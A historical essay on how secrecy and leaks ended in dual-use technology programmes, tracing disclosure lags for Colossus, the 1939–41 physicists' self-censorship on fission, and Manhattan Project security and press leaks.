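# Secrecy and leaks in dual-use technology programmes, and how long disclosure takes

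## Secrecy, leakage and the three lags before disclosure

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. Nuclear fission powers both electricity plants and bombs, and the methods biologists use to study a virus may also help someone make it more dangerous. Governments have often developed such technologies in secret, and companies now do so too. Many of these secrets have ended through leakage, which is any unplanned spread of secret information to outsiders. In other cases, outsiders made the same discoveries independently, or a government chose to publish. The delays have varied widely, and rivals and the public have often learned at different times.

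The documented cases run from 1939, when physicists argued over whether to keep publishing on fission, to the AI companies of 2026. The atomic bomb is among the best studied. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Ord (2022) studies it for insights that might help people now working on artificial intelligence, synthetic biology or nanotechnology. Any such comparison suffers from a selection effect, because nobody can study a secret that never came out.

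### Existence secrets and content secrets

The people who run a programme may want to hide the existence of the programme, device or result (an existence secret), the technical knowledge needed to reproduce it (a content secret), or both.

Legal theorists make almost the same distinction. In 1988 the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele called a secret "shallow" if the outsider at least suspects that there is something to find out, and "deep" if she has no idea. An employee who hears that her boss held a closed meeting about her work faces a shallow secret, and can decide whether to find out more. She would not have that choice if the secret were deep and she had never heard of the meeting. A government likewise has no reason to send spies after a rival's device, or to start its own programme, until it knows of the device.

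The legal scholar Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, applied the distinction to governments. He cited "black" programmes in the United States, whose very existence is classified, but thought that most state secrets lie between the two extremes, with some officials knowing everything, others knowing a part, and most citizens knowing nothing. A secret's depth depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early they learned it. Pozen also noted that almost any secret looks shallow if described broadly enough, a problem for which he had no general answer. Anyone could guess in 1944 that Britain was trying to read German messages, but very few people knew that it had built an electronic machine to do so. Measuring how long a secret lasted therefore requires specifying which fact was secret.

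A programme's existence can become public while its content stays secret. In 1975, for example, Britain released photographs of a wartime code-breaking computer but disclosed almost nothing about how the code-breakers had used it. The reverse happened with public-key cryptography, a way of encrypting messages without first sharing a secret key. Academics published it while the British government was still hiding that its own staff had already invented it.

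### Classification, compartmentalisation and cover stories

Classification is the legal side of secrecy. Officials mark information as secret, only people with clearance may see it, and anyone who passes it on without permission risks punishment. The United States uses three grades: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Under its "born secret" doctrine, nuclear weapons information is classified from the moment anyone conceives it.

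Compartmentalisation means giving each person only the information needed for their own task. *The COLOSSUS* (Randell, 1980) collects examples from engineers who had worked for Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking centre. In February 1941 the director of the Post Office Research Station asked one of his engineers, Thomas Flowers, to take on a problem for Bletchley. Nobody told Flowers's division head, and from then on Flowers reported straight to the director. Flowers also had clearance to know about radar, so he could see that another team's sound-based device for anti-aircraft ranging would probably be obsolete before they finished it, but compartmentalisation prevented him from telling them.

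A cover story is a false or dull explanation that discourages further questions. The mathematician Alan Turing's mother wrote in a biography of him that he had spent the war in the Foreign Office's "Department of Communications", a euphemism for Bletchley Park. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico town where American scientists designed the atomic bomb, families arrived under code names and scientists received cover stories, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* The town was not on any map. Cover stories mainly protect the existence secret, because people wonder what goes on at a guarded site if they have no explanation for it.

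Pozen argued that as more people learn a secret, more of them might reveal it, on purpose or by accident, and insiders exchange more messages that outsiders could pick up. People who each know a part can also compare notes and work out the rest. The kind of insider matters as well. In Pozen's example, a few intelligence officers who share training and a habit of silence plan to assassinate a foreign leader. Once several government lawyers hear of the plan, they may object and take their objections to other officials, so more people learn of it.

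### How secrets end

Secrets get out by seven main routes:

- Espionage: a spy passes material to a rival, who usually has reasons to keep quiet about having it.
- Careless talk and press reports: insiders mention their work, and journalists or historians put the pieces together.
- Defectors and whistleblowers: an insider changes sides, or goes to the public or to legislators out of a belief that the secrecy is wrong.
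- Inference: outsiders reason from physical traces such as large buildings, or notice that scientists in some field have stopped publishing.
- Demonstration by use: whoever sees the effect of the device knows that it exists and works.
- Independent rediscovery: outsiders reach the same result by their own work, without any leak.
- Official release: a government or company publishes, whether by choice, under pressure or because a time limit has run out.

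How a secret gets out largely determines who learns it first. Espionage can inform a rival decades before the public finds out, whereas a newspaper report informs both at once. Official release can also help keep other information secret. The US government published the Smyth Report, its account of the atomic bomb project, in 1945. One motive, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which draws on the historian Alex Wellerstein, was to draw a clear line between what people could and could not discuss. Officials hoped this would slow disclosures by reporters and tens of thousands of former employees.

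### The three lags

All three lags are measured from a result or from the start of a programme. The rival lag ends when a competing state or company learns of the result or programme. The public lag ends when its existence becomes public knowledge, and the technical lag ends when someone openly publishes the content secret.

The rival lag can hardly be longer than the public lag, since rivals also have access to public information. The technical lag is usually the longest of the three, except when outsiders rediscover the content independently. They may then publish it before anyone learns that a secret programme had it first.

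These numbers mean little without a stated starting point. Suppose a government begins work on a device, gets it working after three years and uses it openly after four. A rival's spy reports the programme at the end of the second year, and the public learns of it when the government uses the device. Counted from the start of work, the rival lag is two years and the public lag is four. Counted from the first working result, the rival lag is minus one year, because the rival knew a year before the device worked, and the public lag is one. Counted from first use, the public lag is zero. The start of work is the natural choice for asking whether a large project can stay hidden, while the first working result is better for asking how long its owner was ahead.

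### Colossus, 1943–2000

Colossus was an electronic machine that British code-breakers used against "Tunny", their name for a German teleprinter cipher that carried messages between the High Command and its army groups. The historian of computing Copeland describes it in detail in *Colossus*. Bletchley Park first read current Tunny traffic in July 1942, by hand. That November the mathematician William Tutte found a statistical method. The code-breakers would compare the stream of symbols generated by some of the cipher machine's wheels, after some processing, with the intercepted message at every possible starting position. At the right position the two would agree about 55 per cent of the time, slightly more than chance. Doing this by hand might have taken several hundred years for a single long message.

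In February 1943 Flowers proposed a machine with 1,000 to 2,000 valves, the glass tubes used before transistors. People at Bletchley doubted that so many valves could work reliably, but Flowers began building the machine on his own initiative. The prototype had about 1,600 valves and read 5,000 characters a second. Ten such machines were running when Germany surrendered.

The sources disagree even on the first date. Flowers remembered a trial run of Colossus at Bletchley on 8 December 1943, and the British government's first public statement about the machine also gave December 1943. But Flowers's diary, which came to light after his death, records the machine arriving on 18 January 1944, and a memorandum from the same day agrees. Copeland suggests that Colossus processed its first test tape in Flowers's laboratory in December. It did its first real job on 5 February 1944.

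After the war Churchill ordered the Colossus machines destroyed, but two survived and the government's code-breakers used them until about 1960. The authorities meant to keep Colossus's existence secret indefinitely, but it came out in stages. In 1970 Jack Good, a Bletchley veteran, included a few lines about an unnamed, classified British code-breaking machine of 1943 in an article on the social effects of computers. Randell told Computer Weekly, in *One man's mission to uncover a WWII decryption machine*, that this was the first public revelation he knew of.

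Randell was then collecting documents on early computers, and he describes what followed in *A Turing Enigma* (2012). He wrote to people who had worked with Turing, and several of them told him a little. When he sent his draft back to them for approval, another veteran, Donald Michie, added a good deal more, including the name Colossus and the approximate number of machines. This was much the kind of pooling that Pozen describes. Randell also asked the prime minister, Edward Heath, to declassify the project. Heath refused in January 1972 on the ground that the operation "still has important current implications", as BBC News reported in *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*. Randell published his findings that year all the same, with his informants' permission. In October 1975 the government placed captioned photographs in the Public Record Office. (Randell's two accounts disagree on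 the day: the 20th in one, the 25th in the other.)

Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, dates the end of secrecy about the machine's existence to October 1975. 1972 is also a reasonable date, because anyone who found Randell's paper then could learn the machine's name and who had built it. The photographs added official confirmation, and a BBC television series told the story to a mass audience in early 1977.

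The content secret lasted much longer. Before Randell could present a fuller history in 1976, officials had him remove any explicit statement that the machines were for code-breaking. When Flowers published an account of the first machine's hardware in 1983, he was under orders not to reveal what it did or the weaknesses in Tunny that had let the British break it. Copeland compares this to describing the inside of a radar receiver without being allowed to mention that radar locates aircraft. The United States declassified wartime documents on the function of Colossus in 1996. In June 2000, Britain released *The general report on Tunny*, the 500-page internal history by Good, Michie and Timms (1945), which explains how the British broke the cipher and includes an account of Colossus.

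| Disclosure | Date | Time since Flowers's proposal (February 1943) | Time since first job (5 February 1944) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's lines on an unnamed machine | 1970 | about 27 years | about 26 years |
| First paper to name Colossus | 1972 | about 29 years | about 28 years |
| Official photographs | October 1975 | 32 years 8 months | 31 years 8 months |
| Flowers's account of the hardware | 1983 | about 40 years | about 39 years |
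| US documents on its function | 1996 | about 53 years | about 52 years |
| *The general report on Tunny* | June 2000 | 57 years 4 months | 56 years 4 months |

The public lag is 31 years and 8 months counted from first use, and the technical lag is 56 years and 4 months. Counting from the proposal adds a year to each. The choice of end point matters more here, since treating the 1983 hardware account as the end of the content secret cuts the technical lag by about 17 years. The 2000 date is better because a reader in 1983 could learn how the machine's electronics worked but not what the code-breakers had done with it.

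One part of the content became public much sooner. Colossus had proved that large numbers of valves could compute together reliably, and the American ENIAC, a machine for calculating the paths of artillery shells, demonstrated this publicly just after the war, about two years after Colossus first ran. It looks like independent rediscovery, since a listener at Randell's talk in 1976 recalled that John Mauchly, one of the people behind ENIAC, was openly astonished to hear that the British had been first. Max Newman, who had led the section that used Colossus, and Turing went on to computer projects in peacetime Britain. They took with them what they had learned at Bletchley but could not say where they had learned it.

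The Germans were still using Tunny when they surrendered, so they had probably not learned of Colossus. Copeland writes that John Cairncross, a Soviet spy at Bletchley, was sending raw Tunny decrypts to Moscow around the time of the Battle of Kursk in July 1943. Moscow therefore had direct evidence that Britain was reading the cipher within about a year of Bletchley's first success with current traffic, and some months before Colossus existed. Copeland does not report whether Cairncross or anyone else told Moscow about the machine. Soviet intelligence could have read its name in print in 1972, so the rival lag for the Soviet Union was at most about 28 years from first use and may have been far shorter.

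## Nuclear fission, 1939–1941: physicists decide to stop publishing

The British government could order everyone who knew of Colossus to keep quiet, but nobody could do the same for nuclear fission in early 1939. The physicists who studied fission worked at universities in several countries and routinely published their results. Over the next year and a half, without a government order, a few of them persuaded their American colleagues to stop publishing.

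### Szilard's patent

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently come to England to escape the Nazi persecution of Jews, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron (an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei) struck a nucleus and released two more, each could strike another nucleus, and the number of reactions would grow very quickly. Szilard did not yet know of an element that behaved this way, but he feared that one would make enormously powerful bombs possible. He patented the idea in 1934 and transferred the application to the British Navy, which could keep it secret. He may have wanted to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, but the patent did neither, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), a summary of a longer study of Szilard. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of the same reaction independently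 in 1934, as Ord records, but made little of it.

In 1935 Szilard proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. The historian Weart (1976) describes a cool response in *Scientists with a secret*. Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard had in mind at the time. They suspected he wanted to make money from his patent. They also believed science depended on open criticism and secrecy would corrupt it.

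### The attempt of spring 1939

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, discovered that neutrons could split uranium nuclei. Hahn published almost at once, although the Nazi regime worried him. Szilard, by then in New York, realised that uranium might be the element he had been looking for, if a splitting nucleus released neutrons of its own. According to Ord, only Szilard and Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before the discovery, but once news of fission was out, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of one within about a week of each other.

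Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Fascist Italy, answered Szilard's first request for secrecy with "Nuts!" He considered a chain reaction a remote possibility and put the chance at about 10 per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

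On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might later send a cable proposing to withhold results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own work on fission but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so Joliot-Curie and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. They reported in *Nature* on 18 March that fission releases neutrons.

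The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They finished writing up their experiments on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed for secrecy. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to delay the papers.

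When the French paper appeared, Fermi concluded that there was nothing left to hide. Szilard pointed out that the paper did not give the number of neutrons per fission, which largely determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. He also thought that if Columbia stayed silent, Joliot-Curie would have to stop publishing too, because otherwise the Americans would know his results and he would not know theirs. Fermi and Szilard left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

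While Pegram hesitated, Szilard and his friends worked out a fuller scheme. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group in Washington also studying fission agreed to withhold its future papers. The organisers also enlisted the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important physics paper in the United States.

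The French answered in early April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late. They then said that Joliot-Curie wanted to publish. Pegram did not know how many others had already agreed, and he decided that secrecy was hopeless. According to Szilard, Pegram was also misinformed. Rabi had met a physicist in Illinois who knew the Columbia results and took this as proof that they had spread, but Szilard had told the physicist about them under a promise of secrecy.

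On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. On 29 April, a week after the paper appeared, German officials met secretly to discuss fission, and a secret project followed immediately.

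### The case for publishing

Weart gives several reasons for the French refusal. Joliot-Curie believed in an international fellowship of scientists. His team feared losing credit to others, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. They found it hard to believe that every laboratory would respect a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics department. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have persuaded them. The team also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands, even if everyone kept to the pact.

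The French cable also gave as a reason that an American news service had already told the press about the Washington group's work, but this was a misunderstanding. The Washington physicists had seen only a few neutrons that appear some seconds after fission and cannot sustain a chain reaction. Smyth (1945), in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, better known as the Smyth Report, instead blames a letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

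Ord notes that Fermi and Joliot-Curie had a conflict of interest, since they wanted to publish their own hard-won discoveries. The French did take the military possibility seriously enough to claim it. In May 1939, the month after they refused, they filed a patent on explosive charges that set out basic ideas for an atomic bomb, as Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) report in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*

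The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had a more principled objection. He thought that science had to stay open and above national disputes for the world to progress, and that secrecy threatened this. He also doubted both that fission could produce a devastating explosion and that anyone could keep important results from military experts. But he still agreed to go along with the scheme, and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen not to publish on the subject without consulting him, though he apparently did not send it straight away.

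The practical objections to secrecy were strongest over the long run, because too many capable physicists had heard of fission. But secrecy might have worked for some months for the neutron results. The experiment required a powerful radioactive source and considerable ingenuity. Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were then attempting it, so an agreement between the two would have been enough to delay the news.

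### A committee of physicists takes over

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Americans and Soviets, still neutral, mostly kept publishing. Szilard turned to the committee on uranium that President Roosevelt had set up after a letter from Albert Einstein. He suggested paying young physicists who withheld papers, since they had not yet made their names. The committee did little, and in April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer told the scientists that they should themselves impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

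Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold back a paper he had finished in February 1940, which argued that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He also used the paper to pressure the government, and Einstein wrote in March that it would be published unless someone held it up.

That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was an obvious candidate, and the measurement was encouraging. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had decided in favour of publishing a year earlier, asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi complied.

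In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which the United States later used in one of its two types of atomic bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort was under way, and Turner asked the journal to delay his.

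Three weeks later the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. They had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the letter's publication, which helped settle the argument over whether to keep publishing.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, formalised these private favours. He proposed a censorship committee within the National Research Council, a body of American scientists, and became chairman of its subcommittee on uranium. Journal editors sent him papers they were unsure about publishing, he circulated them among scientists such as Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner, and he told the editors whether to publish. The subcommittee cleared harmless papers and sent sensitive ones only to a small group of researchers. Breit planned to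 publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a tribute to their authors' public spirit, so that nobody would lose credit by waiting. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure.

Within a few weeks Breit controlled what Americans published on fission. Smyth reports that the system remained voluntary and was still nominally running in June 1945. By then few papers reached it, because most physicists had taken up war work.

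Scientists also chose some of the stricter rules that followed. The National Defense Research Committee, a government body led by civilian scientists, adopted compartmentalisation in 1940. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, argues that its leaders wanted to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. The wartime bomb project later extended the practice.

### Did withholding slow anyone down?

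The accounts of Weart and Ord show how differently the main results travelled.

| Result | What the discoverers did | How other countries got it |
|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons, and roughly how many | Published in March and April 1939 | From the journals, at once |
| Carbon is a suitable moderator | Americans withheld their measurement in spring 1940; Soviet physicists published theirs that year | Britain later heard from the Americans; Germany never worked it out |
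| A reactor can make plutonium | Turner held back his paper in May 1940 | Germany worked it out in July 1940 and Britain in early 1941; the Soviet Union learned from spies in 1943 |
| Neptunium | Americans published in June 1940 | Germany had made it by May 1941; the Soviets found the American article in 1943 |

Withholding Turner's paper gained at most about two months against Germany. German physicists then looked for plutonium but had no neutron source strong enough to make a detectable amount. The paper might have helped the Soviet Union, which was three years behind, more than Germany.

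The graphite result is better known. Weart thought that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Quist also suggests that the German effort might have gone differently. In January 1941 Walther Bothe tested graphite made by Siemens and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. Germany relied instead on heavy water, a rare form of water, and never obtained enough of it. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives the conventional account, in which Bothe's measurement was wrong. He found a diffusion length, a measure of how far neutrons travel before being absorbed, of about 35 centimetres, when the correct value was about 50. But *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes Rudolf Peierls, who had worked on the British bomb and thought that Bothe had measured correctly but that his graphite contained impurities too slight for chemists to detect.

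Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) support Peierls in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern values and found that the Siemens graphite absorbed nearly twice as many neutrons as the best American grade. Bothe was therefore right that it was unsuitable. The Americans had exceptionally pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, while German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940.

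Bothe wrongly blamed the carbon itself for the neutron absorption he measured in graphite. To separate the effect of impurities from that of carbon, he burned a sample and measured how much the ash absorbed. But some of the boron, the most troublesome impurity, escapes during burning, which chemists did not fully understand until the 1950s. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen detected the boron some months later, but Bothe apparently never heard of it directly. Park and colleagues calculate that with Hanle's finding and a better figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, Bothe would have come very close to the American value.

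The Germans could therefore have learned from an American paper in 1940 that the fault lay in their graphite, but they would still have had to find purer coke in wartime. The Americans were not yet sure of graphite either. According to EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program*, which reports the same research, tests in January 1941 discouraged Fermi as much as Bothe, and graphite became practical only after the Americans found a suitable coke in Pennsylvania later that year.

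Germany also probably had no bomb programme to mislead. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany never started one, and that its scientists never understood how a bomb would work. They accept that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if a coordinated, aggressive project had begun by about mid-1940, which is when the Americans were holding back the graphite figure and Turner's paper. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German project, thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had, but he agrees that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort needed for a bomb. On either view, the missing graphite figure may have kept Germany further from a working reactor, but it is unlikely to have prevented a German bomb.

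The published papers did less damage than Szilard might have feared. The Soviet measurement of graphite appeared in the *Physical Review*, where German physicists could have read it, but they seem not to have noticed it. A paper by Fermi would probably have attracted more attention. The Soviets made little use of their result because they considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and graphite, and wrongly concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium. Until spies told them about plutonium, they also overlooked the neptunium letter, whose significance even McMillan and Abelson had not seen.

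### What the missing papers revealed

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, so he knew what the journals should have contained. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to urge Stalin to resume research and build one. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biographical note, adds that the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

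Ord, following the historian Richard Rhodes, dates the Soviet realisation to 1940. That seems early, because Breit's system began only in the middle of that year and a reader would have needed some months to notice a gap. If 1942 is right, the lack of publications revealed the programme after about two years. It was then a shallow secret to Flerov rather than a deep one, because he knew that something was being hidden. It is harder to judge how much his letter mattered, since Soviet intelligence had its own sources.

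Ord doubts that the United States had a realistic way to avoid giving this signal. Breit's subcommittee let harmless papers through, but physicists who had moved to secret war work were writing few papers of any kind, so their names would have become scarce in the journals even without censorship.

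## The Manhattan Project: wartime secrecy, press leaks and the Smyth Report

Many of the physicists whose names disappeared from the journals went to work on what became the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves of the US Army took charge in September 1942. In June 1944 the project's contractors employed just over 125,000 people, almost one in every thousand people in the United States. Working conditions were poor and many people left, so about 500,000 worked on the project at some point, according to Ord. Perhaps 6,000 to 10,000 of them were scientists. Breit's subcommittee had only needed the cooperation of physicists and journal editors, but Groves also had to keep builders, engineers and secretaries quiet.

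### How the Army hid the project

The Army chose remote places for its main sites. Scientists designed the bomb at Los Alamos, while workers enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and made plutonium at Hanford, Washington. About 1,200 people had to leave their homes to make room for Hanford. Colonel Franklin Matthias, who ran the site, was worried about the newspapers. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he made a deal with them that they would write nothing about Hanford and he would make sure they got the news when it could come out. He did so on the day of the Hiroshima bombing.

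Because of compartmentalisation, most workers did not know that they were helping to build a bomb. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) recounts that the physicist Henry Smyth, who ran two divisions of the project, joked to the *New Yorker* that the rules forbade him to talk to himself. Szilard and other scientists complained after the war that compartmentalisation had slowed them down.

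Officials also hid the project's cost, which had reached $1.83 billion by the end of August 1945, equal to only nine days of American war spending. The project pioneered or refined the "black" budget, whose purpose officials conceal, and its leaders told Congress very little, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. This secrecy protected the project from American politicians as well as from enemies. Wellerstein, quoted in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, thinks administrators feared losing their funding most of all, because "Congress could have shut the whole thing down".

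The reasons for secrecy changed during the war. Wellerstein's 2021 history, *Restricted Data*, traces the initial secrecy to the fear that Germany would use the same science to build a bomb. Later, officials worried that an early announcement would lessen the bomb's psychological effect on Japan.

Press censorship was voluntary. The Office of Censorship sent editors long lists of topics to avoid and tried to stop offending stories before other papers reprinted them, but it could only rebuke editors who ignored it. On 28 June 1943 its director, Byron Price, asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or "atom smashing". Gizmodo's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Leaked 1500 Times During World War II* prints more of the request. It also covered military uses of heavy water and cyclotrons (machines that accelerate particles) and named eight elements, including uranium and plutonium,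 so any journalist who read it could see which subject the government wanted to hide.

Officials sometimes pursued minor disclosures. In 1945 the University of Chicago's student newspaper printed a profile of Arthur Compton, who directed the project's work there. Two military intelligence officers summoned the editor, Abe Krash, and told him the profile could alert enemy agents to military research in Chicago. Krash later called the warning "kind of preposterous", since anyone eating in the university's dining hall could see Fermi and Szilard having lunch.

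### What the security officers counted

In late 1944 Groves commissioned a classified history of the project, which eventually ran to 36 volumes. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History* reports that only a handful of copies were prepared. The department put the volume on intelligence and security online in 2014.

According to the volume, officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or leaked information from September 1943. Even if that count runs to the end of 1945, it averages more than 50 cases a month. Officers also took corrective action in more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material. The volume also lists over 1,000 "general subversive" investigations, about 200 cases of suspected sabotage and about 100 of suspected espionage.

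Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental, and some cases were false alarms. At a dinner party in March 1945, a naval lieutenant wondered aloud when "we would use the atomic bomb" and said that several thousand people were working on it in Tennessee. He told investigators that he had heard a lecture on atomic power at Harvard in 1942 and had read speculative articles since. He said that anyone who travelled for the government knew of a great secret project in Tennessee, and that he had merely assumed its purpose was atomic power.

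In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached that the power of God was far greater than the energy in uranium-235, the form of uranium used in one type of bomb. Agents traced the sermons to the pamphlet *Startling Power*, which a Bible college in Chicago distributed. The same pamphlet later convinced a patent engineer that his company should look into uranium. His boss wrote to Compton to ask about it, which set off another investigation.

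Other cases were more serious. In 1944, an engineer travelling from New York to Oak Ridge stopped at Penn Station to telephone his wife, then found he had lost a file of highly secret engineering details. A security agent recovered it at the station's information booth. A confidential secretary at Oak Ridge wrote to her uncle that "the product" would soon end the war, then dropped the letter on a bus. The engineer and the secretary both lost their jobs, but officers usually reprimanded offenders, explained the Espionage Act and warned them. The volume attributes people's silence mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers.

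The Atomic Heritage Foundation's figure of about 1,500 leaked secrets is a count of investigations. It includes cases in which people had guessed from public information, and it leaves out leaks that officers never heard about.

The same problem explains the volume's worst mistake, its claim that officers had detected espionage attempts but that prompt action had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes this from a page that the department had accidentally left out of its release. In fact, several Soviet agents had penetrated the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

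The officers had some reason for confidence, because they had found real spies. The FBI and Army Intelligence identified a project chemist, Clarence Hiskey, as a Soviet source and watched the Soviet officer who controlled him, as Klehr and Haynes describe in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*. To observe suspects, one agent worked as a hotel clerk for over two years, and another took a job as a bellhop and rose to bell captain within months. But such methods only work on people already under suspicion, and Klehr and Haynes judged the methods' success by the cases they knew about.

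Aftergood dates the volume to 1944, when the project was still under way. *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says*, a New York Times report reposted by Batvinis (2014), dates it to December 1945. The later date fits better because the volume describes the dinner party of March 1945. So some months after Hiroshima, the Army still believed it had stopped the spies.

### A columnist visits New Mexico

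Wellerstein considers a March 1944 column in the *Cleveland Press* the project's worst press leak. John Raper wrote it after a holiday in New Mexico, and the paper printed his story about a "Forbidden City" on 13 March. He named Los Alamos, identified Robert Oppenheimer as the scientist in charge, and guessed that 5,000 to 6,000 people lived there, behind a fence with mounted patrols. According to local gossip, each mechanic did only part of the work on an object before passing it on.

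Raper did not know what they were making at Los Alamos. He reported local guesses about poison gas and explosives, and said people claimed to have heard tremendous blasts. His favourite story was that Oppenheimer was developing a beam to stop the engines of German aircraft. He also wrongly placed Los Alamos east of Santa Fe, when it lies to the north-west, and wrongly wrote that almost nobody could leave.

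Raper's column exposed the laboratory's existence but not its purpose. It never mentioned atomic energy, though Wellerstein argues that it would have interested a competent spy. Oppenheimer's name pointed to theoretical physics, and the size of the site and the division of labour suggested something important. The blasts may have come from research, begun the previous summer, on explosives for the plutonium bomb.

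Colonel Whitney Ashbridge, the military commander at Los Alamos, wrote to Groves on 18 March that his head of security thought nobody could have prevented the leak, and that Raper had probably combined gossip with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*. Thousands of local people had worked on the construction, and staff went into Santa Fe to shop. The former director of the school that had occupied the site had told Ashbridge that everyone in Santa Fe knew of some scientific project at the site, but had lost interest after several months because they learned nothing more.

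Groves made sure that no other paper reprinted or followed up the story. The Office of Censorship stopped *Time* magazine from running a piece on atom smashing on the West Coast. Groves had Raper investigated and interviewed, and considered having him drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

Neither Germany nor Japan seems to have done much with the column, if they noticed it. Wellerstein attributes this partly to luck. The censors limited the damage by stopping the story from spreading beyond one city's newspaper, but they could not recall the copies already sold.

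### "Deadline"

The March 1944 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction* carried "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about a commando who must destroy a giant bomb. Cartmill described the separation of uranium-235 from ordinary uranium and the danger of an explosion that nobody could control. His bomb did not closely resemble the one at Los Alamos, but uranium separation was one of the project's main problems. Officials thought he could only have learned about uranium separation from classified research, according to Boing Boing (2005).

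That spring the project's security agents questioned Cartmill and his editor, John W. Campbell, as Berger (1984) recounts in *The Astounding Investigation*. They grew more suspicious because Cartmill happened to live in Manhattan Beach, California. According to the writer Robert Silverberg, quoted by Boing Boing (2008), an intelligence officer asked for immediate surveillance of Cartmill. Cartmill told agents that he had taken most of the technical material from Campbell's letters and the rest from general knowledge, according to a passage from Berger quoted by the Lyncean Group.

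An enemy could learn little from Cartmill's story, because the basic ideas had been public for years. In March 1941 the *Montana Standard* told readers that a pear-sized piece of uranium-235 could shoot the Empire State Building into the air, but that separating enough of it was impossible in practice. Flying Cars and Food Pills, a website on past visions of the future, estimates that hundreds or possibly thousands of articles, books, comic strips and films had used atomic power as sensational material. In 1940 *Liberty* magazine had serialised a novel about Nazis using atomic weapons to take over America. Cartmill knew the general physics, but his story did not reveal that the United States was spending heavily on a real bomb.

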